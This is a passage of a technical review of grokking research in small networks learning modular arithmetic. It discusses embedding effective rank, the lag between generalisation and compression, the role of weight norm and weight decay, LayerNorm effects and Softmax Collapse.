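The embedding in these networks is a table with one row of 128 values for each of the 59 numbers. Singular value decomposition, a standard method, splits such a table into independent directions and gives each direction a strength, its singular value σ_i. Effective rank estimates how many directions the table substantially uses. Truong turns the singular values into shares that add up to 1 and then takes the exponential of their entropy:

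q_i = σ_i² / Σ_j σ_j²

effective rank = exp( −Σ_i q_i log q_i )

For a matrix with singular values (1, 1, 1, 1), each squared value is 1/4 of the total, and the effective rank is exp(log 4) = 4. For (3, 1, 1, 1), one share is 0.75 and the other three are 0.083 each, and the effective rank is 2.31. Roy and Vetterli's original definition uses the singular values without squaring them and gives 3.46 for the same spectrum, so values from the two formulas aren't directly comparable.

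No number in the second spectrum is smaller than its counterpart in the first. The effective rank fell only because one direction grew. A falling effective rank can therefore mean either that weak directions are disappearing, which would be feature cleanup, or that strong ones are growing.

For comparison, an embedding with five equally strong frequencies would have an effective rank of 10, because each frequency takes up a sine and a cosine direction. A 59 × 128 table of independent, normally distributed random numbers has an effective rank of about 47.

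### Networks with a fixed norm

Truong's main experiment used a two-layer MLP, a network of fully connected layers, with 256 hidden neurons on top of the embedding. The network learned either addition or multiplication modulo 59. Truong trained it with AdamW on the whole training set for 200,000 steps.

Truong held the weight norm of the entire network constant during each run, at a multiple ρ of the norm that an unconstrained network has when it groks. Truong used nine values of ρ for addition, from 1.00 to 1.40, and seven for multiplication, from 1.05 to 1.35, with six random seeds for each.

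Weight decay can't lower a norm that the experimenter holds fixed. But a fixed norm creates a similar competition between features, because weight used on a direction that contributes little to the answer is unavailable to directions that contribute more.

On addition, the effective rank of the embedding changed as follows.

| Setting | At the grokking step | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
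| ρ = 1.00 | 46 | 42 |
| ρ = 1.05 | 48 | 12 |
| Settings that grokked fastest | about 50 | about 7 |
| Setting that grokked slowest | about 10 | about 4 |

The values between 46 and 50 are about what a table of random numbers would have. When these networks first reached 90% test accuracy, their embeddings still spread their weight over nearly all available directions. Presumably the later layers were selecting the few useful ones.

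Truong reports that the embedding rank at the grokking step was 3 to 5 times its final value in every setting that compressed, with a median of 3.3. Ratios calculated from the rounded figures in the table have a wider range, from 2.5 to about 7.

The effective ranks in the top two rows differ by 4% at the grokking step. By the end of training, one embedding has lost three quarters of its effective rank and the other has barely changed, so a single early measurement would miss most of the difference. The network with ρ = 1.00 did not quite finish learning, and its test accuracy levelled off near 99%.

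Measuring at the grokking step gives most settings a rank that is much too high, but it puts them in almost the right order. The Spearman correlation compares only the order of two lists, and it is −1 when one list exactly reverses the other. It is −1.0 between ρ and the final rank, and about −0.97 between ρ and the rank at the grokking step. Truong's numbers therefore don't support the stronger claim in the paper's abstract, that measuring at the grokking step inverts the trend across settings.

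### The lag

Truong defines two moments in each run:

- **The grokking step** is the first step at which the median test accuracy over the seeds reaches 0.9.
- **The compression step** is the first later step at which the median effective rank has completed 90% of its fall from its value at the grokking step to its final floor, the average over the last tenth of training.

For ρ = 1.05, the rank falls from 48 to 12, so the compression step is when it reaches 15.6. The lag is the number of steps between the rise in test accuracy and the compression step. Its median was 18,000 steps on addition and 17,000 on multiplication, about as long as the networks had taken to grok.

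The 90% is a choice, and the lag depends on it.

| Share of the fall completed | Lag on addition | Lag on multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11,500 | 10,500 |
| 90% | 18,000 | 17,000 |
| 95% | 24,750 | 25,500 |

The remaining distance between the rank and its floor halves every 6,500 to 8,500 steps. This decline seems gradual, a little like exponential decay, so the compression step marks one point along it rather than a sudden drop. Truong therefore treats "at least 10,000 steps" as the reliable claim.

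Networks with a larger fixed norm grokked later, but they did not reliably compress later. For addition, Truong reports a correlation of 0.29 between ρ and the compression step across nine settings, down from 0.95 in an earlier version with only five.

Truong turned these rules into software that other researchers can run on their own training logs. The program does not compute a lag if the run ended before the rank reached its threshold. It also checks whether the floor had levelled off, and it leaves out settings such as ρ = 1.00, where the rank hardly fell. Including ρ = 1.00 could produce a false finding that the norm affects grokking and compression in opposite ways.

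### Was the test loss flat?

Truong reports test accuracy but not test loss, so it remains unclear how much of the lag falls within the joint plateau. However, Truong's ratios imply that raising the accuracy threshold from 0.90 to 0.99 makes the grokking step about 4,000 steps later, which still leaves a lag of about 20,000 steps. A good deal of the compression therefore happened while accuracy was between 99% and 100%.

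The test loss may have been falling during that time. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, describe an MLP that learned addition modulo 97 with squared error, where the ideal output for the correct answer is 1. Test accuracy was already 100% at step 20,000, but the median output for the correct answer rose from 0.604 at that step to 0.722 by step 50,000, roughly halving the squared error on that output.

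Over the next 50,000 steps, the median output rose slowly to 0.732, while the effective rank of the first layer fell from 107 to 104. The outputs were nearly flat, and the weights were still changing slightly. Truong's networks may have gone through both stages during their lag, with the test loss falling for the first several thousand steps and then flattening. Logging the test loss would show whether they did, with almost no extra work.

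### Free weight decay and transformers

The excess rank at grokking also appeared when Truong let the norm change freely under weight decay. In the MLP, the median effective rank fell from 37 to 18 on addition and from 35 to 18 on multiplication. On parity it fell from 23 to 3. The participation ratio and the stable rank, two other ways of counting directions, were also 1.4 to 2.2 times as high at grokking as at the end.

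The effect was smaller in a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 59. With a fixed norm, the embedding's rank at the grokking step was typically 1.34 times its final value. The ratio was 1.48 for the unembedding, which turns the network's internal values into scores. With free weight decay, the ratios were 1.36 for the embedding and 1.38 for the unembedding. The median lag was about 27,000 steps, or 63% of the time to grok.

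Part of the gap between the two architectures may come from the use of different rank formulas. The transformer factors for fixed norms use Roy and Vetterli's definition, which doesn't square the singular values, while the factors of 3 to 5 for the MLP use squared singular values. In the example above, changing the singular values from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (3, 1, 1, 1) lowers the rank by a factor of 1.73 with squaring and 1.15 without it.

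The transformer results are also less certain. Truong trained three seeds per setting, and only 30 of the 39 networks reached 90% test accuracy. Networks with the same fixed norm took from about 1,000 to more than 100,000 steps to grok, and several settings in the lag estimate had only one network that generalised.

### The effect of LayerNorm

How much excess rank a network has at grokking depends on how much of the compression it has already completed. Truong measures this with the fraction

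(r_start − r_grok) / (r_start − r_floor)

where the three values are the effective ranks at the start, at the grokking step and at the end. Suppose the rank starts at 50 and ends at 10. A fraction of 0.87 means that the rank at grokking is about 15, or 1.5 times its final value. A fraction of 0.25 means that it is 40, or 4 times its final value.

Truong compared three networks under free weight decay for up to 60,000 steps.

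| Network | Compression complete at grokking | Rank at grokking relative to final rank |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer without LayerNorm | 0.87 | about 1.5 |
| MLP | 0.66 | about 1.5 |
| Transformer with LayerNorm | 0.25 | about 3.2 |

LayerNorm shifts and rescales a network's internal values for each token to a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned scale and offset. It was the only difference between the two transformers, so the contrast between 0.87 and 0.25 is fairly direct evidence that it matters. However, the comparison used few seeds, and Truong claims only the direction of the effect, not its size.

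Truong says LayerNorm defers compression. The fraction alone can't show this, because it would also fall if LayerNorm made the network grok sooner while the embedding compressed at its usual speed.

Truong's fraction also includes shrinkage unrelated to generalising. Mehendale and Chopra trained similar transformers without LayerNorm, with a weight decay of 1 and a learning rate of 0.001. By step 4,000, decay had reduced the random starting weights to 2% of their size. This alone lowered the effective rank of the neuron layer's input weights to about 60% of its initial value, whether or not the network later grokked. Truong's fraction includes this kind of early drop only if the network groks after it.

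With that caveat, the value for the transformer without LayerNorm has some independent support. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, 78% of the total fall in the embedding's effective rank came before grokking and 22% after. The 78% is not far from Truong's 87%, even though Mehendale and Chopra used a different modulus, a different rank formula and an accuracy threshold of 95%.

Truong also tested an explanation for the LayerNorm result. LayerNorm makes the layers after it insensitive to the overall scale of their inputs, so perhaps the network can reach the right answers while its embedding is still spread out, and the embedding compresses later as the norm changes. Truong built a transformer that only divides each token's embedding by its root-mean-square size, which gives the same insensitivity to scale without the other parts of LayerNorm.

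Before running the test, Truong set two conditions for accepting the explanation. The fraction had to be below 0.40, and the correlation between weight norm and rank after grokking had to be below −0.30. The correlation met its condition at −0.56, but the fraction was 0.90, so Truong rejected the explanation.

The test rules out a fairly narrow version of the idea, since it normalised only the embedding, while LayerNorm acted in several places in the other network. Truong lists mean subtraction, the learned scale and the placement in each layer as still to be tested.

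### A false floor

A measurement can only be called too early by comparison with a final value, and a value that seems final can also be temporary. Some of Truong's MLPs with a weight decay of 0.5 grokked at an effective rank of about 22 and stayed there for a while. Long after grokking, their weight norm roughly doubled and the rank fell to about 4.

Someone who ended the run on the plateau would have concluded that the rank at grokking was final, when it was more than five times the rank the network later reached. Truong's program checks that the floor has levelled off, but a run that ended on the plateau at 22 could also pass that check. Truong acknowledges that no such procedure can prove that a network has finished changing.

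This second collapse was also probably not cleanup, because the norm was growing. Mehendale and Chopra analyzed a similar late fall in their MLP, where the effective rank went from 114 to 104 between steps 20,000 and 100,000. It fell because the strong directions grew while the weak ones changed little. The largest singular value of the first layer rose from 112 to 218, while the combined size of the 63 weakest directions rose only from 316 to 344.

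They traced this growth to the constant ε in the AdamW update. Late in training the gradients were so small that ε dominated the denominator, and AdamW behaved like plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 100,000. When they continued the runs from step 20,000 with an ε a hundred times larger, the norm shrank and the rank stayed near 118.

In this MLP, weight decay limited the fall in effective rank after grokking. The rank dropped by 14.9% without decay but by only 0.5% with a decay of 0.1, because decay held back the growth of the strong directions. Truong's MLPs also had a higher final rank under stronger decay when weight decay was free. So a lower effective rank does not always mean that weight decay has removed more residue.

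Truong found that in MLPs with a fixed norm, every increase in the norm lowered the final rank, on both tasks. Truong planned in advance to check this law on the transformer, and it failed there. The correlation between the fixed norm and the embedding's final rank was 0.14, compared with −1.0 in the MLP. For the transformer's internal activations, the correlation was 0.82, meaning that a higher norm tended to go with a higher rank. The law also failed in the MLP when the norm was free to change, where the correlation between final norm and final rank was 0.4. Truong presents the law's failure as a negative result.

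### Does low rank arrive with generalisation?

*Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights* (Yunis, Patel and colleagues, 2024) describes a tendency towards low rank in many kinds of networks, from small grokking experiments to image and language models. According to Truong, the paper reports that the drop in validation loss at grokking coincides with the discovery of low-rank solutions in all the weight matrices. Truong disputes "coincides" because the embedding's rank reached its lowest value at least 10,000 steps later.

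The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different parts of the fall in rank. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, test accuracy reached 95% after about 12,000 steps on average. The rank of the neuron layer's input weights began its main fall about 1,900 steps before that point and fell fastest about 900 steps after it. On a plot of the whole run, the fall in rank and the rise in accuracy would look simultaneous. Truong's compression step marks when the fall is nearly over, which necessarily comes later.

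The result also depends on which matrix is measured. Mehendale and Chopra counted how many directions carry 99% of a matrix's squared weight and compared networks at the same training step. At step 15,000, the averages were as follows.

| | Not yet grokked (8 networks) | Already grokked (21 networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Input weights of the neuron layer | 67 | 22 |
| Embedding | 44 | 32 |

Around the transition, the neuron layer's input weights had lost two thirds of their directions, while the embedding had lost only about a quarter. Compression therefore seems to happen at the moment of grokking if one looks mainly at the neuron layer, but in the embedding it was a slow process that had only begun.

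AlQuabeh, Bojković and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer*, got a different result again. They trained MLPs on modular arithmetic with a much weaker weight decay, 0.001 or 0.005, and tracked the rank of the product of the embedding and the first layer. The rank fell in all their runs, but it kept changing after generalisation only in the run where the embedding had a higher learning rate than the rest of the network. Truong adds that in their experiments the rank of the embedding itself stayed largely stable.

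The product of the embedding and the first layer can lose rank while the embedding itself keeps its rank. If the first layer stops using a direction of the embedding, that direction no longer affects the answer, however large it is. The transformer trained by Nanda and colleagues is a mild example, since its embedding ended training with a sixth frequency that the later layers hardly used. Such residue may therefore stay in an embedding indefinitely if it does no harm and weight decay is too weak to remove it. Truong concluded that the law relating norm to final rank could not explain the stable embeddings, because it predicts strong compression there. The disagreement remains open, and resolving it would require running both experiments with the same modulus, architecture and optimiser settings.

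Weight decay may not be necessary for low rank. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that neither grokking nor low-rank weights occurred without enough weight decay. But Mehendale and Chopra's MLP grokked in all five runs without any, and its rank still fell somewhat afterwards.

### Replications and rank limits

Truong's paper is a single-author preprint, and no one seems to have directly replicated it. Truong does not name any published study that reached a wrong conclusion by measuring rank at the grokking step, so it is unclear how much the practice has misled researchers.

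Mehendale and Chopra's experiments, the closest independent check on Truong's results, support the order of events better than the size of the effect. In all 45 runs of their MLP, across three tasks, the rank began to fall only after test accuracy had reached 95%. The delay averaged 6,400 steps on the main task. But the rank fell by only about 10%, compared with a factor of 3 to 5 in Truong's experiments, and it fell because some directions grew. Their MLP had no separate embedding and used a different loss and activation function, so the smaller fall doesn't show that Truong's numbers are wrong.

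They also tested whether the extra directions are useful before they disappear. They limited the rank of the transformer's embedding from the first step by writing it as a product of two narrower matrices. Because this factoring changes training by itself, they compared these networks with ones that used a product with no rank limit. Without a limit, all five networks grokked. With limits of 32, 24, 16 and 8 directions, only 5 of 20 did within 25,000 steps, although a finished embedding in their unrestricted networks needs only about 8 directions to keep its accuracy.

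Fewer networks grokked with 32 directions (one in five) than with 24 (four in five), so chance probably played a large part in the failures. But the networks do seem to need extra directions in the embedding to find the solution, even though they later concentrate it in a few.

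## What the weight norm shows and what it misses

The weight norm is probably the easiest internal measure to log. It requires no test set or knowledge of the finished solution, and weight decay acts on it directly. But a falling norm doesn't show which weights have shrunk.

### A neuron with one stray frequency

For example, a neuron with amplitude 3 at its key frequency and amplitude 1 at one other frequency has a weight norm proportional to √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.16. The key frequency accounts for 90% of the neuron's power (squared weight). The neuron could then change in several ways.

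| Change | Key amplitude | Stray amplitude | Change in norm | Share at key frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | | 90% |
| Both halve | 1.5 | 0.5 | −50% | 90% |
| Only the residue shrinks | 3 | 0.1 | −5% | 99.9% |
| Only the key frequency grows | 6 | 1 | +92% | 97% |
| Only the key frequency shrinks | 1.5 | 1 | −43% | 69% |

Removing nearly all the residue lowers the norm by only 5%, while halving all the weights lowers it by 50% without making the neuron any purer. In the last row, the norm falls sharply and the neuron becomes less pure.

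If a share s of a neuron's squared weight is initially at the key frequency, removing the rest (the residue) lowers the neuron's norm by a fraction 1 − √s. The reduction is 5% for s = 0.9 and 29% for s = 0.5. Cleanup alone can halve the norm only if residue initially makes up three quarters of the squared weight.

### Why a falling norm might clean features

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, made the weight norm central to their explanation of grokking. They trained networks at many fixed norms by rescaling the weights after every step. The final training loss, plotted against the norm, was L-shaped, high for small norms and close to zero above a certain value. The test loss was U-shaped, with its minimum near that value. A network with large weights can therefore fit its training set at a norm where it generalises badly, and it stays there until weight decay brings the norm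 down.

In a transformer trained on addition modulo 113, the weight norm peaked during overfitting and fell below its initial value as the network generalised. With the norm held at 0.8 times its usual initial value, training and test accuracy rose almost together.

Liu and colleagues also describe how a falling norm could improve features. In a simplified addition task, they varied the embedding from one that placed numbers in order along a line to one that placed them at random points. The layers after the embedding could fit the training set with either when their norm was large, but needed an orderly embedding when it was small. On this account, weight decay shrinks those layers until the disorder in the embedding starts to raise the training loss, and the gradient then reduces the disorder. If this is right, the norm has to fall before the features improve.

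### The norm at the grokking step

Truong and colleagues measured the weight norm at the grokking step in an MLP learning addition modulo 59. With a weight decay of 3, the norm stayed between 48.7 and 49.1 across a tenfold range of learning rates, although the grokking step itself varied sevenfold. But the norm was higher for smaller weight decays, at about 49, 55 and 63 for weight decays of 3, 1 and 0.3, and it rose from 42 to 67 as the modulus increased from 29 to 97.

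*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) found that networks with different architectures had similar norms at grokking. It used the root-mean-square (RMS) norm, which is the weight norm divided by the square root of the number of weights. In five networks of width 512, with one seed each, the RMS norm at grokking averaged 0.0219, with a standard deviation of 0.0032. A ReLU network grokked at 0.0219 and a network with GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, at 0.0225, even though the ReLU network took about seven times as long.

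The agreement across architectures is weaker than it looks. One transformer grokked at a normalized weight norm of 0.0254 with a weight decay of 1, and another at 0.0160 with a weight decay of 5. The agreement also depends on dividing by the number of weights, which is about 3.3 million for the transformers and 1.2 million for the MLPs, judging by their layer sizes. Without that division, the weight norms at grokking range from about 23 to 46.

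Manir and Rupa also measured the features of fully trained networks. The five strongest frequencies carried 98.5% of the embedding's Fourier power in a transformer, but only 74.7% in a GELU network and 75.6% in a ReLU network. One of the transformer's five is the constant, which doesn't help tell numbers apart. At matching settings, the transformer had a lower RMS norm at grokking than the GELU network (0.0160 against 0.0225) but a higher ordinary norm (roughly 29 against 24). So whether the purer network had smaller weights depends on the norm used.

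In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) compared each run's weight norm when training accuracy passed 99% with its norm when test accuracy passed 95%. Of the 20 MLPs whose norms Kataria tracked, 14 had a real delay between the two points. The norm was lower at the later point in all 14, and the median ratio of the later norm to the earlier one was 0.42.

A ratio of 0.42 means that 82% of the squared weight had gone, which is far more than the 5% change in norm in the table above. But weight decay would shrink the norm of any network that has already fitted its training set, and Kataria chose the 20 networks from runs that grokked. Networks that decayed for as long without generalising would be the natural comparison. Kataria also conjectures that generalisation happens when the ratio crosses a threshold between 0.3 and 0.5, but in about a quarter of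 the runs the ratio was 0.54 or higher.

The norm at memorisation did not predict the grokking step (rank correlation 0.06), but networks whose norm fell faster grokked sooner. This is partly arithmetic, because if two networks lose a similar fraction of their norm before they grok, the one that loses it faster groks first.

### Holding the norm fixed

These measurements can't show whether the norm controls grokking or just happens to fall at the same time. To test this, Truong and colleagues waited until the network had memorised its training set, then multiplied all its weights by a common factor at every step to hold the norm at ρ times its usual value at grokking. They ran 16 seeds for each setting, with the same starting weights and data split as the unmodified runs.

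| ρ | Norm | Median grokking step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 |

The networks grokked at whatever norm they were held at, so grokking did not require a particular norm. Between ρ = 0.85 and 1.25, the grokking step was roughly proportional to exp(7.6ρ), so each increase of 0.1 in ρ slightly more than doubled it. At ρ = 1.30, a few seeds had not finished after 30,000 steps, which makes the median there slightly too low.

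Networks held at ρ = 1.00 took about as long to grok as free ones, so the rescaling itself didn't cause the speed-up at low norms or the delay at high norms. A single rescaling followed by normal training changed the grokking step by only about 15%, since the norm drifted back. The speed-up at low norms was no greater than stronger weight decay would give. The delay at high norms is harder to compare with the effect of weight decay, because the free runs in this comparison used weight decays from 1 to 8 and none grokked at norms that high. But a weight decay of 0.3 gives a norm of about 63 at grokking, close to the norm at ρ = 1.15, so weaker decay might account for part of the delay.

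One objection is that larger weights delay grokking only because they make each step proportionally smaller. In Truong and colleagues' runs, this effect seems too weak to explain the delay. Going from ρ = 0.85 to 1.30 makes the relative step about 1.5 times smaller but delays grokking 19-fold, while raising the learning rate eightfold at a fixed norm of ρ = 1.30 speeds up grokking by less than a factor of two. More likely, larger weights delay grokking because they produce larger scores, which bring the training loss closer to zero and leave weaker gradients to build new features.

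The experiment shows that the norm affects when these networks generalise, but not that it makes their features clean. Truong and colleagues note that the embedding's frequencies became more concentrated while the norm was falling, but they claim only that the two changes coincided. Features can also change without any change in the norm. In most of Truong's fixed-norm MLPs, the embedding's effective rank kept falling long after grokking.

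The result also doesn't apply to every network. With LayerNorm, the total norm at grokking varied with the learning rate and the amount of data, because LayerNorm cancels changes in the scale of the weights before it. Only the norm of the unembedding, which comes after the last LayerNorm, stayed nearly constant. On sparse parity, the norm at grokking depended on the amount of training data.

### The same norm with different features

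A more direct test is to keep two networks at the same norm throughout training and compare their features. Howe (2026) did this in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, using a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97. Howe added a second loss that pulls together the network's internal representations of training examples in the same group, and varied only the grouping. When examples were grouped by their sum, the second loss raised the weight norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150. Howe then trained ordinary networks without the second loss, rescaling their weights at every step to match those norms exactly.

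| Training | Runs that generalised within 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 of 10 |
| Groups with the same a + b | 22 of 30 |
| Groups with the same a − b | 14 of 15 |
| Random groups | 0 of 20 |
| No groups, norm copied from the a + b runs | 0 of 15 |

The networks with copied norms memorised, and the Fourier concentration of their embeddings never rose, even when Howe copied the norms of a run that had grokked twice as fast as usual. A norm curve therefore doesn't determine which features a network forms.

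The a − b groups are wrong for addition, but representing them takes the same waves of a and b that addition needs. Nearly all of those networks generalised, though usually no faster than ordinary ones. Howe concludes that a network can generalise at a high norm if something else pushes it towards suitable features. That fits badly with the idea that the norm must fall before features can improve.

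However, the experiment doesn't refute the delay law. The copied norms were two to three times the usual value, far above the range that Truong and colleagues tested, so after 50,000 epochs a very long delay would look the same as failure. Howe also found that holding the norm low made ordinary networks grok a median of 8.6 times faster.

### Short changes in weight decay

In the theorem of Boursier and colleagues, small weight decay sets only the speed of the slow drift. If this holds, temporarily changing the weight decay should change when a network generalises but not the solution it reaches. Lin and Wang (2026) tested something very close to this prediction in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*.

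They saved the complete state of a training run, including the optimiser's running averages, every 25 epochs during the training plateau. From each saved state they started ten copies of the run, called branches. In each branch they raised or lowered the weight decay by 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 or 0.25 for 500 epochs, then restored the original value. They recorded how much earlier or later each branch generalised than the original run. Repeating this for 70 runs on three tasks took 239,260 branches.

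The changes were small. At the learning rate of 0.001, an extra 0.25 of weight decay for 500 epochs makes a weight with no loss gradient about 12% smaller than it would otherwise have been, and the extra 0.05 makes it 2.5% smaller.

Lin and Wang's main task is parity matching, where the network has to decide whether two numbers from 0 to 47 are both even or both odd. In one example run, the network fitted its training set by epoch 375 and reached 95% test accuracy at about epoch 9,600. Changes to weight decay before about epoch 5,000 shifted that time unpredictably, and a larger increase could have less effect than a smaller one, or the opposite effect. The shifts became predictable between epochs 5,000 and 5,500, when test accuracy was still at chance. From then on, the more weight decay they added, the earlier the branch generalised, and the more they took away, the later it did.

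They also checked whether the branches reached the same solution as the original run. They took the weights of a branch and of the original run when each first reached 95% test accuracy, and measured the test loss at 51 points on the straight line between them. A rise in the middle, called a barrier, suggests that the two networks found different solutions. The barrier was high when weight decay was changed early and fell towards zero for later changes, although the ordered shifts in timing remained.

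This result adds an earlier stage to the slow-drift picture. Late in the plateau, the networks behave roughly as the theorem describes, with weight decay controlling how fast they change and hardly affecting where they end up. This behaviour begins some time after the network fits its training set. In the example run, it began about halfway through the plateau, and until then a small change could still alter the outcome. In modular addition, the barriers were already low well before the shifts became ordered, so the two changes don't always happen at the same time.

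The theory also suggests how large the shifts should be. If progress depends only on λ multiplied by time, adding 0.25 to a weight decay of 5 for 500 epochs has the same effect as training for 25 more epochs at 5, so the network should generalise 25 epochs earlier. Lin and Wang check whether the shifts are ordered and proportional to the dose, but they don't compare their size with such a prediction.

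During the plateau on parity matching, the average weight norm stayed within about 4% of its value when the network first fitted the training set. Changes in the norm were almost uncorrelated with changes in how orderly the responses were (median correlation −0.03 over 30 runs). Anyone watching only the norm would have missed the change in how the network responded to weight decay.

However, Lin and Wang also tracked the parity rule directly in four of these runs. Restricted loss, adapted to this task, began to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss. The pattern for the rule was nearly absent from the last hidden layer until the network generalised. By these measures, the features barely improved while the norm was flat, and both changed at around the same time, so the norm did not miss a feature cleanup. The ordered responses are evidence about grokking time, and they appeared thousands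 of epochs before any measured change in feature purity.

### Why the norm falls in some networks and barely in others

The norm fell more clearly before generalisation on the other two tasks.

| Task | Weight decay | Runs analysed | Norm before generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity matching | 5.0 | 30, from a pool of 1,000 | nearly constant |
| Parity of 3 digits out of 50 | 1.5 | 24, from a pool of 508 | falls |
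| Addition modulo 67 | 2.0 | all 16 | falls |

Weight decay was strongest in the network whose norm barely moved. With a weight decay of 5, each weight loses 0.5% per epoch, and without a loss gradient it would halve in about 140 epochs. The norm stayed level for thousands of epochs only because the loss kept replacing what decay removed. If u is the movement of the weights w caused by the loss, then under small steps

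(‖w‖²)′ = 2w·u − 2λ‖w‖²

The weight norm stays constant when the part of the update u that points along the weight vector w exactly offsets the decay. The part of u at right angles to w changes the direction of the weight vector but not its length, so a network can reorganise its features while the norm stays constant.

How far the norm falls therefore depends on how much of the old weight is still needed to keep the training loss low. Weight decay shrinks starting weights that don't help lower the training loss, so a network with many of them shows a large fall whether or not it ever generalises. Memorising weights persist until a solution with a smaller norm replaces them. The norm then falls by roughly the difference between the norms of the two solutions, so it should fall little if the memorising solution's norm was already small. This may partly explain parity matching, where the network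 has only 267 different training pairs and two possible answers, but nobody seems to have tested it.

The weight norm can also fail to show the loss of residue because useful weights are growing at the same time. In He and colleagues' modular addition runs, the norm was still rising while each neuron's weaker frequencies faded, much as in the fourth row of the neuron table. Truong saw effective rank fall late in training while the norm roughly doubled.

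The 4% figure may also not be typical of the task because of how Lin and Wang chose their runs. They kept only parity matching runs with at least 5,000 epochs between fitting the training set and the rise in test accuracy, and 105 of 1,000 met all their criteria. They point out that such a long plateau requires growth and decay to stay balanced for a long time. Selecting for long plateaus therefore probably selected for a steady norm.

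### What a norm reading can certify

Within one setup without LayerNorm, the weight norm helps predict grokking time. If it stays well above the value at which similar networks usually grok, a long delay is likely. Applying this to another modulus, weight decay or architecture requires a new reference run.

The norm can sometimes also rule out pure memorisation. Varma and colleagues trained networks on random labels, which gives a benchmark for the norm needed to memorise a training set of a given size. If a network fits the real labels equally confidently at a much smaller norm, it must be using some regularity in the data. The gap has to be large because the benchmark varies between seeds. Even then, the regularity could be a partial rule, such as giving the same answer when the two numbers are swapped, and the neurons could still contain stray frequencies.

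The norm is not enough to tell whether features are clean or have finished changing. For modular addition, an easy improvement is to log each neuron's squared input weight as two curves, one for its strongest frequency and one for the rest. This works because the squared weight splits exactly between frequencies. The two curves distinguish all five rows of the neuron table and show whether a falling norm comes from residue or from the feature itself.

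Lin and Wang's method could also test whether weight decay drives cleanup after generalisation. They began all their changes in weight decay before test accuracy had risen. On the joint plateau, grokking has already happened, so its timing can't change, but applying the same short changes there could show whether the residue curve falls sooner under stronger decay.

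## Long training without weight decay

The simplest way to find out what weight decay does is to set it to zero and keep training. With cross-entropy loss, however, this also lets the logits grow without limit, so the loss can keep falling for a long time while the features stay the same.

### Scaling up the logits

Suppose a network chooses between two answers, and on every training example the right answer's logit is 10 higher than the wrong one's. The cross-entropy is then 0.000045. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, making every weight 10% larger multiplies the logits by 1.1² = 1.21. The gap between the logits grows to 12.1, and the loss drops to 0.0000056, about an eighth of its previous value. The network's answers, each neuron's spectrum and each layer's effective rank stay the same because every weight has grown by the same factor.

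In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto and colleagues call this process naïve loss minimisation. They measured how closely the weight updates of networks learning modular addition pointed in the direction that only scales the logits. After the networks had fitted their training sets, the cosine similarity in the output layers rose to 0.9, where 1 would mean pure scaling.

Without weight decay, the loss can keep falling on a logarithmic plot after the features have stopped changing. In the three-weight model, by contrast, the weights moved while the loss was flat.

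Weight decay puts a limit on the scaling. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, worked out this limit for AdamW. When a weight w has stopped moving, the gradient step and the decay cancel:

g / (|g| + ε) + λw = 0

If the gradient g is much smaller than ε, this gives |g| ≈ ελ|w|. The gradient shrinks roughly as exp(−m), where m is the right answer's lead over all the wrong answers combined. So m should settle near log(1/ε), which is 18.4 for the usual ε of 10⁻⁸. In their networks with λ = 1, m settled at 17.9, and without weight decay it kept rising.

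### When rounding stops the learning

A large lead m also causes rounding errors. To compute the loss, the software adds exp(−m) to 1. In 32-bit arithmetic the sum rounds to exactly 1 once m exceeds about 16.6, and in 64-bit arithmetic once it exceeds about 36.7. The computed loss and the gradient for the right answer's logit are then both zero, although the wrong answers' logits still receive small gradients. Prieto and colleagues call this Softmax Collapse.

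"Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability" reports experiments on MLPs trained without weight decay on addition modulo 113. With 40% of the pairs used for training, test accuracy never improved. With larger training sets, it began to rise but stopped when Softmax Collapse set in, which happened later in 64-bit arithmetic than in 32-bit. Artificially removing the correct answers' gradients from a generalising network at epoch 6,000 also stopped learning, which is good evidence that Softmax Collapse stops learning because these gradients are missing.

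The same error can undo what a network has already learned. Barron and colleagues trained an MLP without weight decay to compute a² + b² modulo 97. At around step 1,250, the lead reached the 32-bit limit and test accuracy fell from 61% to 23%. With a corrected formula for the same loss, it rose to 85%. In a separate experiment with the corrected loss and a weight decay of 0.2, accuracy on this task reached 100%. Weight decay therefore probably does more than prevent rounding errors, although the two experiments used different values of ε.

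A run without weight decay may therefore fail because the network needed the decay or because its arithmetic broke down first. According to Barron and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues used 64-bit arithmetic, which delays the problem but doesn't remove it. Prieto and colleagues add that learning can stop early if Adam's ε is too large.

Prieto and colleagues found two ways to make networks generalise without weight decay. The first, StableMax, replaces the exponential in softmax with a function that grows only linearly for positive logits. With it, the MLP that had failed on 40% of the pairs grokked while its weight norm rose substantially. StableMax does more than fix rounding, because it also makes the loss fall much more slowly as the logits grow.

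Their second method removes the part of the gradient that points along the weight vector. With plain gradient descent, each step is then at right angles to the weights, so by Pythagoras's theorem the norm can't fall. With this method, a transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 iterations, without overfitting first. In that experiment, generalisation required neither weight decay nor a falling norm.

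### Grokking with a rising norm

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) present their results in *When Data Falls Short* as refuting the idea that weight decay drives grokking. Their one-layer transformers learned addition and subtraction without weight decay, while the weight norm rose throughout. This seems at first to contradict Nanda and colleagues, whose transformer did not grok when they set weight decay to zero.

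But Singh and colleagues helped their networks learn by using distillation, which trains one network (the student) to match both the outputs of another (the teacher) and the correct answers. The teacher had already grokked the same operation with a different modulus.

| | Nanda and colleagues | Singh and colleagues |
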